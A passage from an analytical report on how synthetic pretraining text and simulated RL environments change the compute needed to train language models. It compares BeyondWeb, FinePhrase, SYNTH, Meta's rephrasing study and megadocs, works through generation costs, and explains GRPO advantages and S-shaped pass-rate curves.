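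The 7.7× figure combines the effects of rewriting and better source pages. BeyondWeb's rewritten text comes from a selected part of DCLM, which is much more heavily filtered than RedPajama. DatologyAI also rewrote RedPajama itself into questions and answers, following WRAP. That raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 56.6 to 58.4 percent, while BeyondWeb raised it to 63.7. So simple rewriting of the baseline's own pages produced about a quarter of the gain, and the rest came from better prompts, better source pages or both. The 2.7× figure is a fairer test of the recipe, because Nemotron-Synth also starts from selected pages.

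DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a data-curation platform that includes the rewriting system, and in a blog post about BeyondWeb it invites companies that want to train models "faster, better, or smaller" to get in touch. According to Niklaus and colleagues, DatologyAI hasn't released the dataset, which makes the results hard for others to check.

Su and colleagues reported benchmark scores instead of a speedup. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 73 percent of which came from the dataset under test. The average score over ten benchmarks was 57.0 with DCLM, 57.8 with the full Nemotron-CC, and 60.1 with a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC, about half of which was question-and-answer text. DCLM is a strong baseline, so a gain of three points is impressive. But Su and colleagues both changed the filtering and added synthetic text,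 so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rewriting.

### Meta's study

Kang and colleagues used one set of procedures to train more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their baseline was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made three kinds of synthetic text from the same source: articles in the style of Wikipedia, questions and answers, and textbooks. They measured loss on 15 collections of outside text, including books, court opinions and scientific papers.

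Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. With a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, the model reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not.

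Some of these results are less certain at larger scales. The fitted curves extend to 8 trillion tokens, forty times as many as in the longest training run. As the previous section explained, loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss can produce a large compute ratio. Synthetic text also helped less as models grew. In the projections for larger models, rephrased text alone fell behind web text, and mixtures with two thirds rephrased text became slightly worse than those with one third.

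The study also found that word frequencies in Common Crawl, not in the rewritten text, were closest to those in the test collections. This casts doubt on the idea that rewritten text helped because it resembled the test text. However, word frequencies are a crude measure of style, and collections of books and papers don't resemble question-answering benchmarks.

### FinePhrase

Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting prompts by training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. In the standard set-up, half the tokens were synthetic and half came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. The pages that the generator rewrote also came from FineWeb-HQ. The score is an average over 12 benchmarks and isn't comparable with DatologyAI's percentages.

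| Training data | Score | Difference from FineWeb-HQ | Difference from DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 | 0 | −1.95 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | +1.95 | 0 |
| Nemotron's synthetic dataset | 13.54 | +1.72 | −0.23 |
| "Summarize" prompt | 13.01 | +1.19 | −0.76 |
| "Continue" prompt | 13.73 | +1.91 | −0.04 |
| Nemotron's question-and-answer prompt | 14.58 | +2.76 | +0.81 |
| Math word problems | 15.31 | +3.49 | +1.54 |

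Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM as their main baseline and conclude that most existing prompts offer little beyond well-filtered web text. Their four new formats (math problems, tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions) all beat DCLM. With SmolLM2 as the generator, the table format reached 17.18.

DCLM is the right comparison for a developer choosing among datasets. FineWeb-HQ is a better control for the effect of rewriting, because it is the text the generator started from. Even summaries improved the score by more than a point over FineWeb-HQ.

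Repeated runs with different seeds had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49, so DCLM, Nemotron's dataset and the "Continue" prompt are practically tied in the table. The math format's 1.54-point lead over DCLM is larger than this noise, but about 0.9 points of it come from SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a given passage. The math format scored 53.81 on that test and DCLM scored 42.56, a large enough gap to affect the average of 12 tests. The math format did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

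The paper acknowledges that such gains may come partly from training on text that resembles the benchmarks' format. It also reports a check for leaked test material, which found slightly fewer documents overlapping with the benchmarks in the rewritten text than in its FineWeb-HQ source, but about twice as many per billion tokens as in DCLM. In the worst case, 0.057 percent of documents overlapped, so leakage probably doesn't explain the gains.

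### Why the results differ

| Study | Baseline | Model size and training tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | C4, noisy web text | 1.3 billion; 300 billion | Task accuracy | About 3× |
| *BeyondWeb* | RedPajama, lightly filtered | 8 billion; 180 billion | 14 benchmarks | 7.7× |
| *BeyondWeb* | Nemotron-Synth plus RedPajama | 8 billion; 180 billion | 14 benchmarks | 2.7× |
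| Kang and colleagues | Common Crawl, unfiltered | Up to 3 billion; up to 200 billion | Loss | 5–10× with one third rephrased text; no gain from rephrased text alone |
| Niklaus and colleagues | DCLM, heavily filtered | 1.2 billion; 21 billion | 12 benchmarks | From 2.0 points worse to 3.4 points better |

The choice of baseline probably explains the most variation in reported gains. Filtering and rewriting both remove clutter, so some of the gain from rewriting disappears when the baseline is already clean. Su and colleagues describe DCLM's filter as a classifier trained to recognize instructions with answers and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply, so it also selects for some of the explanatory style that rewriting adds. This would explain why Nvidia's synthetic text was well ahead of RedPajama in DatologyAI's tests but only level with DCLM in Hugging Face's.

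One small experiment supports this explanation. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote DCLM pages as tutorials and mixed them with original DCLM text. This mix scored 13.69, no better than DCLM alone at 13.77. Mixing the same tutorials with FineWeb-HQ instead raised the score to 14.77. Some of the benefit credited to rewriting may therefore come from combining two different collections. However, Niklaus and colleagues tested only the tutorial format, and a stronger format might still have improved on DCLM.

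Studies may also recommend different mixing ratios because they measure different things. Loss on books and papers measures how well a model predicts ordinary human prose, while many benchmarks measure how well it answers questions. Kang and colleagues, who measured loss, found that about 30 percent rephrased text was best. This figure is approximate because the ratios they list for their detailed search jump from 20 to 50 percent. In their small runs, the best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5 percent. Niklaus and colleagues, who measured benchmark scores, got the best results with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text. Their average score rose from 15.1 with 10 percent synthetic text to 15.8 with 30 percent and 16.8 with 60 percent.

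Both studies found that mixing synthetic text with web text worked better than using synthetic text alone. In Hugging Face's tests, removing the web text lowered the tutorial format's score from 14.30 to 12.32, but the math format's score only from 15.31 to 15.20. The math format alone still beat DCLM, so Meta's finding that rephrased text needs to be mixed with web text may not apply to every format or every test.

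The length of training could affect the comparison. In DatologyAI's longer runs, the advantage of simple formats levelled off, while that of more varied text kept growing. A run of 21 billion tokens may end before this difference appears. Hugging Face's tests of larger models (up to 6.2 billion parameters) don't settle the question because they also stopped at 21 billion tokens.

The "Continue" and "Summarize" prompts are a poor test of BeyondWeb, although Niklaus and colleagues label them with its name. DatologyAI published both as simple methods to compare with its own. In its tests, continuation scored 46.2 percent, summaries 46.7 and the full recipe 50.4. Hugging Face's scores of 13.73 and 13.01 are consistent with DatologyAI's finding that the simple prompts are weak, but they don't test the full recipe or the company's claim of a 2.7× speedup. By contrast, the Nvidia prompts were the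 published originals. The question-and-answer prompt did best of the five, which supports Su and colleagues' decision to use only that kind of synthetic text in their high-quality subset.

There is good evidence that adding rewritten text to web text improves small and medium-sized models. A speedup of several times over raw or lightly filtered text is plausible. The gain over a strong filtered collection is smaller and depends on the rewriting prompt, and none of these studies reports it as a compute multiplier. The speedups exclude the compute used to generate the text.

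### Opposite verdicts on SYNTH

SYNTH is a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from the AI company Pleias, built mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It is meant to replace both pre-training and post-training. A generator writes about 100 questions for each passage, varying their language, difficulty and style. Another model uses the passage and a related one to write the answer and a chain of reasoning. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, so that the trained model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently. Other parts of the dataset cover arithmetic, creative writing, editing and multiple-choice questions.

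*It's All Training* (2026) compares three 600-million-parameter models that Pleias trained with the same compute, one each on SYNTH, English Wikipedia, and educational PDF documents. The two models trained on ordinary documents couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so Pleias briefly post-trained them. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

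Niklaus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. SYNTH scored 10.03, the lowest of the four existing synthetic datasets they tested and well below DCLM's 13.77. It scored lower than DCLM on all 12 benchmarks.

The two tests rewarded different abilities. In Pleias's test, the SYNTH model averaged about 42 percent on multiple-choice questions and the two other models about 25 percent, roughly the score from guessing among four options. SYNTH teaches question answering throughout training, while only about 0.2 percent of the other models' compute went to post-training. Pleias argues that format can't be the whole explanation, since its model stayed ahead after the others were post-trained. That is reasonable, but scores near chance reveal little about what those models knew. Hugging Face's test compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model could score well without having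 learned to reply to questions. It also gave a SYNTH model little chance to use the reasoning it was trained to write out.

The baselines differed as well. The Wikipedia model processed the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, although Su and colleagues cite evidence that repetition has diminishing returns after about four passes. Pleias didn't compare SYNTH with a large filtered web collection such as DCLM. Hugging Face did, but its rule for mixing in web text covers the prompts it ran itself, and it doesn't say whether it also mixed web text with existing datasets such as SYNTH. If it trained on SYNTH alone, the result is weak evidence of how SYNTH would perform in a mixture.

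SYNTH's narrow range of sources is a weakness. Pleias says its models lag on benchmarks that reward broad knowledge of the web. It also asked its largest model about Wikipedia subjects inside and outside the dataset. The model declined to answer for 20 percent of the subjects inside it and 67 percent of those outside. When it did answer, 82 percent of its checkable claims were correct for subjects inside the dataset, compared with 62 percent for those outside. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7 percent of the subjects outside SYNTH and was right 81 percent of the time. SYNTH looks like an efficient way to teach a small model a defined body of knowledge and how to answer questions about it, but a poor substitute for general web text.

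### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this rate exactly. If the model generates 1,000 documents, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that none mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would a third trained only on the second's output. Repeating the process removes more of the rare material, and the generator's errors and overused patterns can build up.

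The way developers generate text can speed this up. Kang and colleagues, for example, restricted their generator at each step to the most probable tokens, which together made up 95 percent of the probability. This avoids nonsense but also excludes unusual wording.

Some theoretical work predicts harm even in the first generation. Kang and colleagues cite experiments in which a small model collapsed when only 1 percent of its training data was synthetic. Their own results for rephrased text contradict this as a general rule. They found no deterioration at the scales they tested, and models trained on a mixture of rephrased and web text did much better than those trained on web text alone. Rephrased text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, but its benefits outweighed this.

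The paper interprets the poor results for textbooks as consistent with model collapse. That may be right, but an experiment with only one generation of training on synthetic data can't distinguish collapse from a simpler explanation, that textbooks leave out much of what appears in the test collections. The harm also doesn't seem lasting, since it was largest in small runs and the mixture with one third textbooks eventually did better than web text.

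The study can't show what happens over several generations, because it used only existing models to generate text, not the models it trained. Its main measure, average loss, could also hide the disappearance of rare facts. Rephrasing probably slows any collapse, since each new document starts from an existing page. Mixing in original web text probably slows it too. But many current models have trained on synthetic text, so when developers use them as generators, the output is already at least second-generation.

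## The compute spent on making synthetic data

The speedups in the previous section exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic text. In some projects this adds little to the total, but in others it is several times the compute used for training.

### Adding up the operations

Researchers call the model that trains on the synthetic text the student. Its training follows the 6ND rule, but a generator only runs forward and needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token. It has to process the source page as well as the text it writes. The full sum is

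total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × G × (R + W) + T,

where N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens, and G is the generator's parameters. R and W are the tokens the generator reads and writes, including any output the developer later discards. T is the compute spent on training the generator.

In DatologyAI's BeyondWeb comparison, a student model with 8 billion parameters trained on 23.2 billion tokens, 40 percent of them synthetic. Suppose that an existing model with 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic part, that it read as many tokens as it wrote, and that the developer kept all of its output. These are assumptions, not DatologyAI's figures. The generator would have read 9.3 billion tokens and written another 9.3 billion, using 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (18.6 × 10⁹), or about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding this to the student's training compute of 1.11 × 10²¹ FLOP lowers the multiplier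 from 7.8 to 6.1.

The table varies the assumptions one at a time. The baseline is always 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Illustrative case | Generation per student (FLOP) | Total per student (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation ignored | 0 | 1.11 × 10²¹ | 7.8 |
| 8-billion generator, one student | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.41 × 10²¹ | 6.1 |
| The same, with half the output discarded | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.71 × 10²¹ | 5.1 |
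| 3-billion generator, one student | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.22 × 10²¹ | 7.1 |
| 70-billion generator, one student | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 3.71 × 10²¹ | 2.3 |
| 8-billion generator, four students | 0.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.19 × 10²¹ | 7.3 |

Reusing the text to train more students restores most of the lost speedup, because the developer spends compute on generation only once but on training for every student. With ten students, the multiplier is 7.6. The other students might be different sizes of the same model, later versions, or models that other groups train on a public dataset.

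The table is based on the assumption that all generators produce equally useful text. This is nearly true for the 3-billion-parameter case, since DatologyAI found that generators with 8 billion parameters were only marginally better than those with 3 billion.

Under the same assumptions, with each synthetic token used once, generation takes (2/3) × s × (G ÷ N) times as much compute as training, where s is the synthetic share of the training tokens. The number of tokens cancels out, so for a given synthetic share the ratio depends only on the size of the generator relative to the student. For a student with 1 billion parameters and a generator with 8 billion, generation would take more than twice as much compute as training. Small experiments therefore tend to give too high an estimate of the relative compute that generation needs in a large run.

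### Why writing takes longer than its FLOP suggest

During training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. During generation, the model must finish one token before starting the next, so the chip fetches the parameters again for each new token and spends much of its time waiting for them. Generating many documents at once lets each fetch serve all of them, but the chip must also store intermediate results for every earlier token of every document, which limits how many documents fit in memory.

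For FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues generated about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, helped them reach this speed. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, that is 3 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 6 percent if the model read as many tokens as it wrote. A training run usually achieves 30 to 50 percent.

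If generation in the BeyondWeb illustration ran at 6 percent utilization and training at 40 percent, the generator would need about 1,390 H100-hours and the student 780. The RedPajama run would need 6,070 H100-hours, only 2.8 times their total, or 5.4 times the total per student if four students shared the generated text. A generator with 8 billion parameters might achieve higher utilization than 6 percent.

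### Costs that developers have published

Few developers publish how much compute they used to generate their synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues collected figures for several datasets, all in H100-hours. For SYNTH, the table uses the developers' own more recent figure from *It's All Training*.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 1.1 million |
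| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Several fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 33 million |

FinePhrase's headline saving of up to 30 times is measured in tokens per GPU-hour against REWIRE, an earlier dataset made with a much larger model that generates a plan before each rewrite. The saving in total GPU-hours is smaller, at 24 times, because FinePhrase is the larger dataset. FinePhrase produced about 2.5 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as SYNTH.

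A small generator saves compute only if its text is good enough, and the evidence that it can be is fairly strong. With the math-problem prompt and a student of 6.2 billion parameters, replacing a 270-million-parameter generator with a 1-billion one raised the benchmark score by 2.46 points. Going from 1 billion to 12 billion added only 0.21 points, which is within the noise between runs, and a 27-billion generator did slightly worse than the 1-billion one. With REWIRE's more complicated prompt, however, a 4-billion generator scored 14.58 and a 1-billion one scored 13.72. Larger generators may also help with harder material than the study's benchmarks test.

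Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training a small student model. The study's least compute-intensive configuration took 8 GPU-days (192 GPU-hours) for one experiment. By the 6ND rule, training its 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens would take about 106 GPU-hours at 40 percent MFU. The most compute-intensive configuration took over 15 GPU-months.

The SYNTH account is unusual because it includes failed and exploratory work. The project used 16,044 GPU-hours, including 10,804 for generation and 4,936 for training. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 of the total, so a figure for that dataset alone would leave out most of the GPU-hours the project used. The total excludes 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 133 million tokens of examples for training the generators.

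Including the compute used to make the data changes the comparison between SYNTH and ordinary documents. The three models with 600 million parameters used about the same compute for training. But the developers also divide the compute used to make the final dataset equally among the four models they trained on it, which adds 1,536 GPU-hours to each. With 843 GPU-hours of training, the SYNTH model's total is 2,379, more than twice that of either other model (about 945 for the Wikipedia model and 1,019 for the one trained on PDF documents). The SYNTH model is still far better on the developers' tests.

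The compute used to generate SYNTH can be divided among the models equally or in proportion to their training compute. The smallest SYNTH model, with 56 million parameters, trained for about 11 hours on 16 chips, or 176 GPU-hours, so an equal share of the generation compute is almost nine times what its training used. A proportional division would assign more to the larger models. Because Pleias released the dataset, others can also train on it, and each additional model lowers the average share.

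*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) introduces a system called SynPro. A generator with 1 billion parameters rewords a small collection of web pages, or turns them into questions, comparisons and worked reasoning. When the student, the model being trained on this text, stops improving, reinforcement learning updates the generator, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to the source page, and useful to the student at that point. The generator then writes a new batch, and the process repeats for three rounds.

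| Student | Training the generator (GPU-hours) | Writing the text | Training the student | Share spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 26 | 33 | 162 | 26.7% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 29 | 89 | 496 | 19.2% |

The share falls for the larger student partly because the generator stays the same size. It is low for both students because they train on the text many times. The smaller student processed 48 billion tokens, although the original collection had 0.8 billion. In a comparison without this reuse, Yu and Xiong put SynPro's total compute at 5.0 times that of repeating the original text for the smaller student and 2.6 times for the larger one.

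Training the generator may save more compute than it uses, because fewer documents have to be discarded. Before the training, 34.8 percent of its reformatted documents were faithful to their source, and afterwards 96.1 percent were. Without this training, a developer who discarded the unfaithful documents would have to generate almost three for every one kept. The same model supplied the training reward and judged faithfulness in this test, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

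### Whether to count the teacher's training

None of these accounts includes the compute used to train the models that wrote the text. A developer who downloads an open generator doesn't spend that compute, but whoever trained the generator did. Llama 3 8B, for example, took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 500 times the total for one student in the BeyondWeb illustration. A developer who trained such a model only to write this dataset would need to train 96 students on it before the compute saved made up for the compute spent.

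In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model may also need to be counted. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examined a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or had other uses, provided that the amount of student training stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the teacher had to be trained for a single student, spending the whole compute budget on ordinary training gave a better model. With enough data or compute, distillation had no advantage in either case.

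The results don't apply exactly to synthetic text, where the student learns from words instead of probabilities. But they show that the same method can be efficient or wasteful depending on whether the teacher already exists.

The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that it produced the capability the student learns. If a student learns chemistry from a larger model's answers, its small training run doesn't show that chemistry now takes little compute to learn. A forecaster who treats every such student as an algorithmic advance will overestimate how fast frontier developers can reach abilities that no existing model has.

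One argument against including the teacher's training compute is that the developer trained the teacher for many purposes and doesn't have to train it again to generate text. If every student's figure included the teacher's full training compute, an industry total would also count the same computation many times.

Each argument is right for a different forecast. A forecast of when a new capability will first appear should include the compute used to train the teacher, or at least a share of it, because no stronger model is available to copy. A forecast of when a smaller developer can afford an existing capability should include only the cost of generating the data and training the student. This second forecast assumes that the teacher remains available at a price the smaller developer can pay.

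How much the generator matters also depends on what it contributes. A generator that supplies facts from memory passes on learning that the student would otherwise have to do itself, while one that only rearranges a page passes on much less. Small generators work about as well as large ones, which suggests that rephrasing is mostly rearrangement. Yu and Xiong tested this more directly in SynPro by replacing the outside generator with a version of their own 400-million-parameter student, and most of the gain remained. But outside models still judged the text, so the system wasn't fully independent of other developers' training runs.

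The European Commission's guidelines include synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For distilled models, they also include the original model's compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge. Otherwise, a developer could distil a model above a regulatory threshold into a similar model below the threshold.

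### When text is scarcer than compute

So far the purpose of synthetic text has been to save compute. A developer who has run out of good text may instead want to spend more compute to get more out of the same text. Just repeating the text in training soon brings diminishing returns.

Yu and Xiong tested SynPro, a method for training on limited text, by giving each student model a tenth of the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They measured the result in effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same benchmark score in a single pass. For the 400-million-parameter student, SynPro gave 34.1 billion effective tokens, 5.2 times the 6.6 billion from repeating the text. The ratio was 3.7 at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 at 2 billion.

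These ratios are not compute multipliers. The smallest student trained on 48 billion tokens to get the benefit of 34.1 billion fresh ones, so training on fresh text would have taken less compute even if generation had taken none. The 1.1-billion-parameter student trained on 56.8 billion tokens to get the benefit of 57.4 billion fresh ones, which is roughly equal, but generation took additional compute. Repetition stopped helping much earlier, and the published rates imply that SynPro used about six times as many GPU-hours as repetition for the smallest student and 1.8 times as many for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy was about four points higher with SynPro than with repetition in both cases.

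Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, study a more extreme case, in which a student with 300 million parameters had only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each of the 164,000 documents. For each method, the team tuned the number of passes over the real text, the proportion of synthetic text and other settings. They measured loss on unseen text from the original web collection, so the student couldn't do well just by learning the style of the rewritten text.

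Their main idea is to combine everything generated from one page into a single long document, called a megadoc, instead of shuffling the versions among unrelated pages. One method, called stitching, joins the versions end to end and puts the original last. Another, called latent thoughts, cuts the original into pieces and inserts at each cut a passage of reasoning that leads from the text before it to the text after it.

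| Training text, with 32 generations per document | Data efficiency | Gain in average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled versions | 1.48× | 5% |
| Stitched megadocs | 1.64× | 6% |
| Latent-thought megadocs | 1.80× | 9% |

Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency against a well-tuned model trained only on the real text. They used a scaling law for that kind of training to estimate how much real text this baseline would need to match the new method's loss. A data efficiency of 1.80 means that the baseline would need about 360 million tokens to match the loss that the new method reached with 200 million tokens of real text.

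Much of the advantage of megadocs comes from longer training. With the best settings, students could take five times as many steps on megadocs as on shuffled versions before overfitting. With the settings tuned for shuffled versions, megadocs still led, but their lead stayed roughly constant instead of growing with the number of generations.

Generating the synthetic data takes more compute than training on it. Writing 32 shuffled versions of every document produces about 3.7 billion tokens and takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting the compute the generator uses to read its input. Training the student on these versions took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Generating them makes sense for a rare language or a specialized field in which no more text exists, but not for a developer who could download another 160 million tokens of ordinary web pages.

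The generator in this study was also far stronger than the student, so some of the gain may be distillation. Kim and colleagues tested this with a student five times as large, and the improvement in loss grew. It should have shrunk if the text helped only by making up for the student's weakness. The result is encouraging, but even the larger student was much weaker than Llama. The team is more concerned about distillation when the generator adds its own reasoning, as in latent thoughts, than when it only rephrases, so the 1.80 figure is the least certain to hold without a stronger generator.

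## Simulated environments for training language-model agents

Models learn from synthetic text by imitating it, and from simulated environments by attempting tasks that are scored. Nobody has published a compute multiplier for environments, and the available studies measure the gains in other ways.

### Inside a coding environment

A typical coding environment contains a real software project with a known fault. Suppose a calendar library treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't. An environment for this bug might have four parts:

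| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | An instruction: "February 1900 has 29 days in this library. Fix the bug." |
| Sandbox | An isolated container with an operating system and the library's code from just before the real fix |
| Tools | Commands for searching files, editing them and running programs |
| Scoring tests | One test that fails until the bug is gone, and 40 older tests that should keep passing |

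In one rollout, the model searches the code for "leap", opens the right file, changes the rule, runs the library's own tests and stops. The environment then runs the scoring tests and gives the rollout a 1 if they all pass and a 0 otherwise. Each rollout starts from a fresh copy of the sandbox, so edits from earlier rollouts can't affect it.

Other environments imitate websites, spreadsheets or business software. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. They report that a coding environment often holds a single task, because setting up another repository takes fairly little work, while a replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks.

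### One update from eight rollouts

Most of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give its central formula, in which each rollout receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

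Suppose three of eight rollouts fix the leap-year bug. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77.

The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in the three successful rollouts more probable, and those in the five failures less probable. It doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones, so a pointless search in a successful rollout becomes more probable too. Such accidents average out only over many rollouts. To limit the size of each update in GRPO, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, typically by 20 percent.

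| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts fail or all succeed, every score equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the task, although generating the rollouts took just as much compute.

If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of n rollouts includes both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight rollouts, this probability is 99 percent for a task the model solves half the time, but only 15 percent for one it solves 2 percent of the time. With 64 rollouts, the probability for the harder task rises to 73 percent. This fits the preference of several of Barber and Denain's interviewees for tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one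 success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

### How environments change the compute needed

Task difficulty has the most direct effect. When rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, a task with a 2 percent pass rate takes an average of about 54 rollouts to produce one group with both passes and failures, compared with about eight for a task with a 50 percent pass rate. The model may learn more from solving the harder task, so this ratio isn't a compute multiplier, but it shows that badly matched tasks waste compute.

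The right difficulty also changes as models improve. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a way to make existing environments harder automatically. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5 from 86.67 to 28.57 percent and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 82.86 to 5.71 percent. Developers can use the same approach to update tasks that have become too easy for a model.

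Variety matters because a model can learn the quirks of a few environments instead of a general skill. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments, each a small application with a database and about 35 tools. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on only 10 of these environments did very badly on outside tests, probably because it had overfitted. It did much better with 100 environments and better again with 526.

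Unreliable scoring makes the wrong behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model under three scoring methods, changing nothing else, and tested it on BFCLv3, a tool-use benchmark. When a language model judged each rollout from its transcript, the benchmark score rose from 53.8 before training to 55.5. When code checked the database instead, the score rose to 60.0, and when the judge could also see the results of the code's checks, it rose to 65.9. The combined method also scored highest on this benchmark at the two other model sizes, although code alone didn't always beat the judge alone.

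### More rollouts, more tasks or more kinds of environment

Developers use "scaling environments" to mean several things, which Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to separate in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. A developer with the leap-year environment could collect more rollouts on the same bug. It could also add tasks by finding other bugs in the library, which the model would fix with the same tools. Or it could add a new kind of environment, such as an online shop, where the actions and their effects are different. Zhang and colleagues argue that extra rollouts and tasks mainly improve performance under familiar rules, and that agents need new kinds of environment to learn to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

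*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its environment. Most training keeps the harness fixed.

Studies also count environments differently. In SCALER, a system described below, an "environment" is a programming puzzle that can be generated in many versions, all of which the model answers in plain text. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, adding such puzzles is closer to adding tasks than to adding environments. A thousand environments in one paper may therefore offer less variety than a hundred in another.

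### Learning speed and the ceiling

Pass rates can't exceed 100 percent and often level off well below it. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve instead of the power law that researchers use for pre-training loss:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging the formula gives the compute needed to reach a target pass rate R:

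C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1/B).

Two methods that differ only in C_mid have the same multiplier at every target, but the multiplier depends on the target if their ceilings differ. In an invented example, both methods start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The baseline has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, while the new method has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| Target pass rate | Baseline (GPU-hours) | New method (GPU-hours) | Multiplier |
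|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 1,333 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 10,000 | 6,667 | 1.5 |
| 0.49 | 58,000 | 10,545 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | Never | 28,000 | None |

A short test would favour the baseline, as with loss curves that cross. But for targets above 0.50 there is no multiplier, because the baseline can't reach them with any amount of compute.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe, ScaleRL, and tested it by reversing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 updates, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

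In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Its estimated ceiling was 0.645, compared with an implausible 1.0 from a power law fitted to the same data. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

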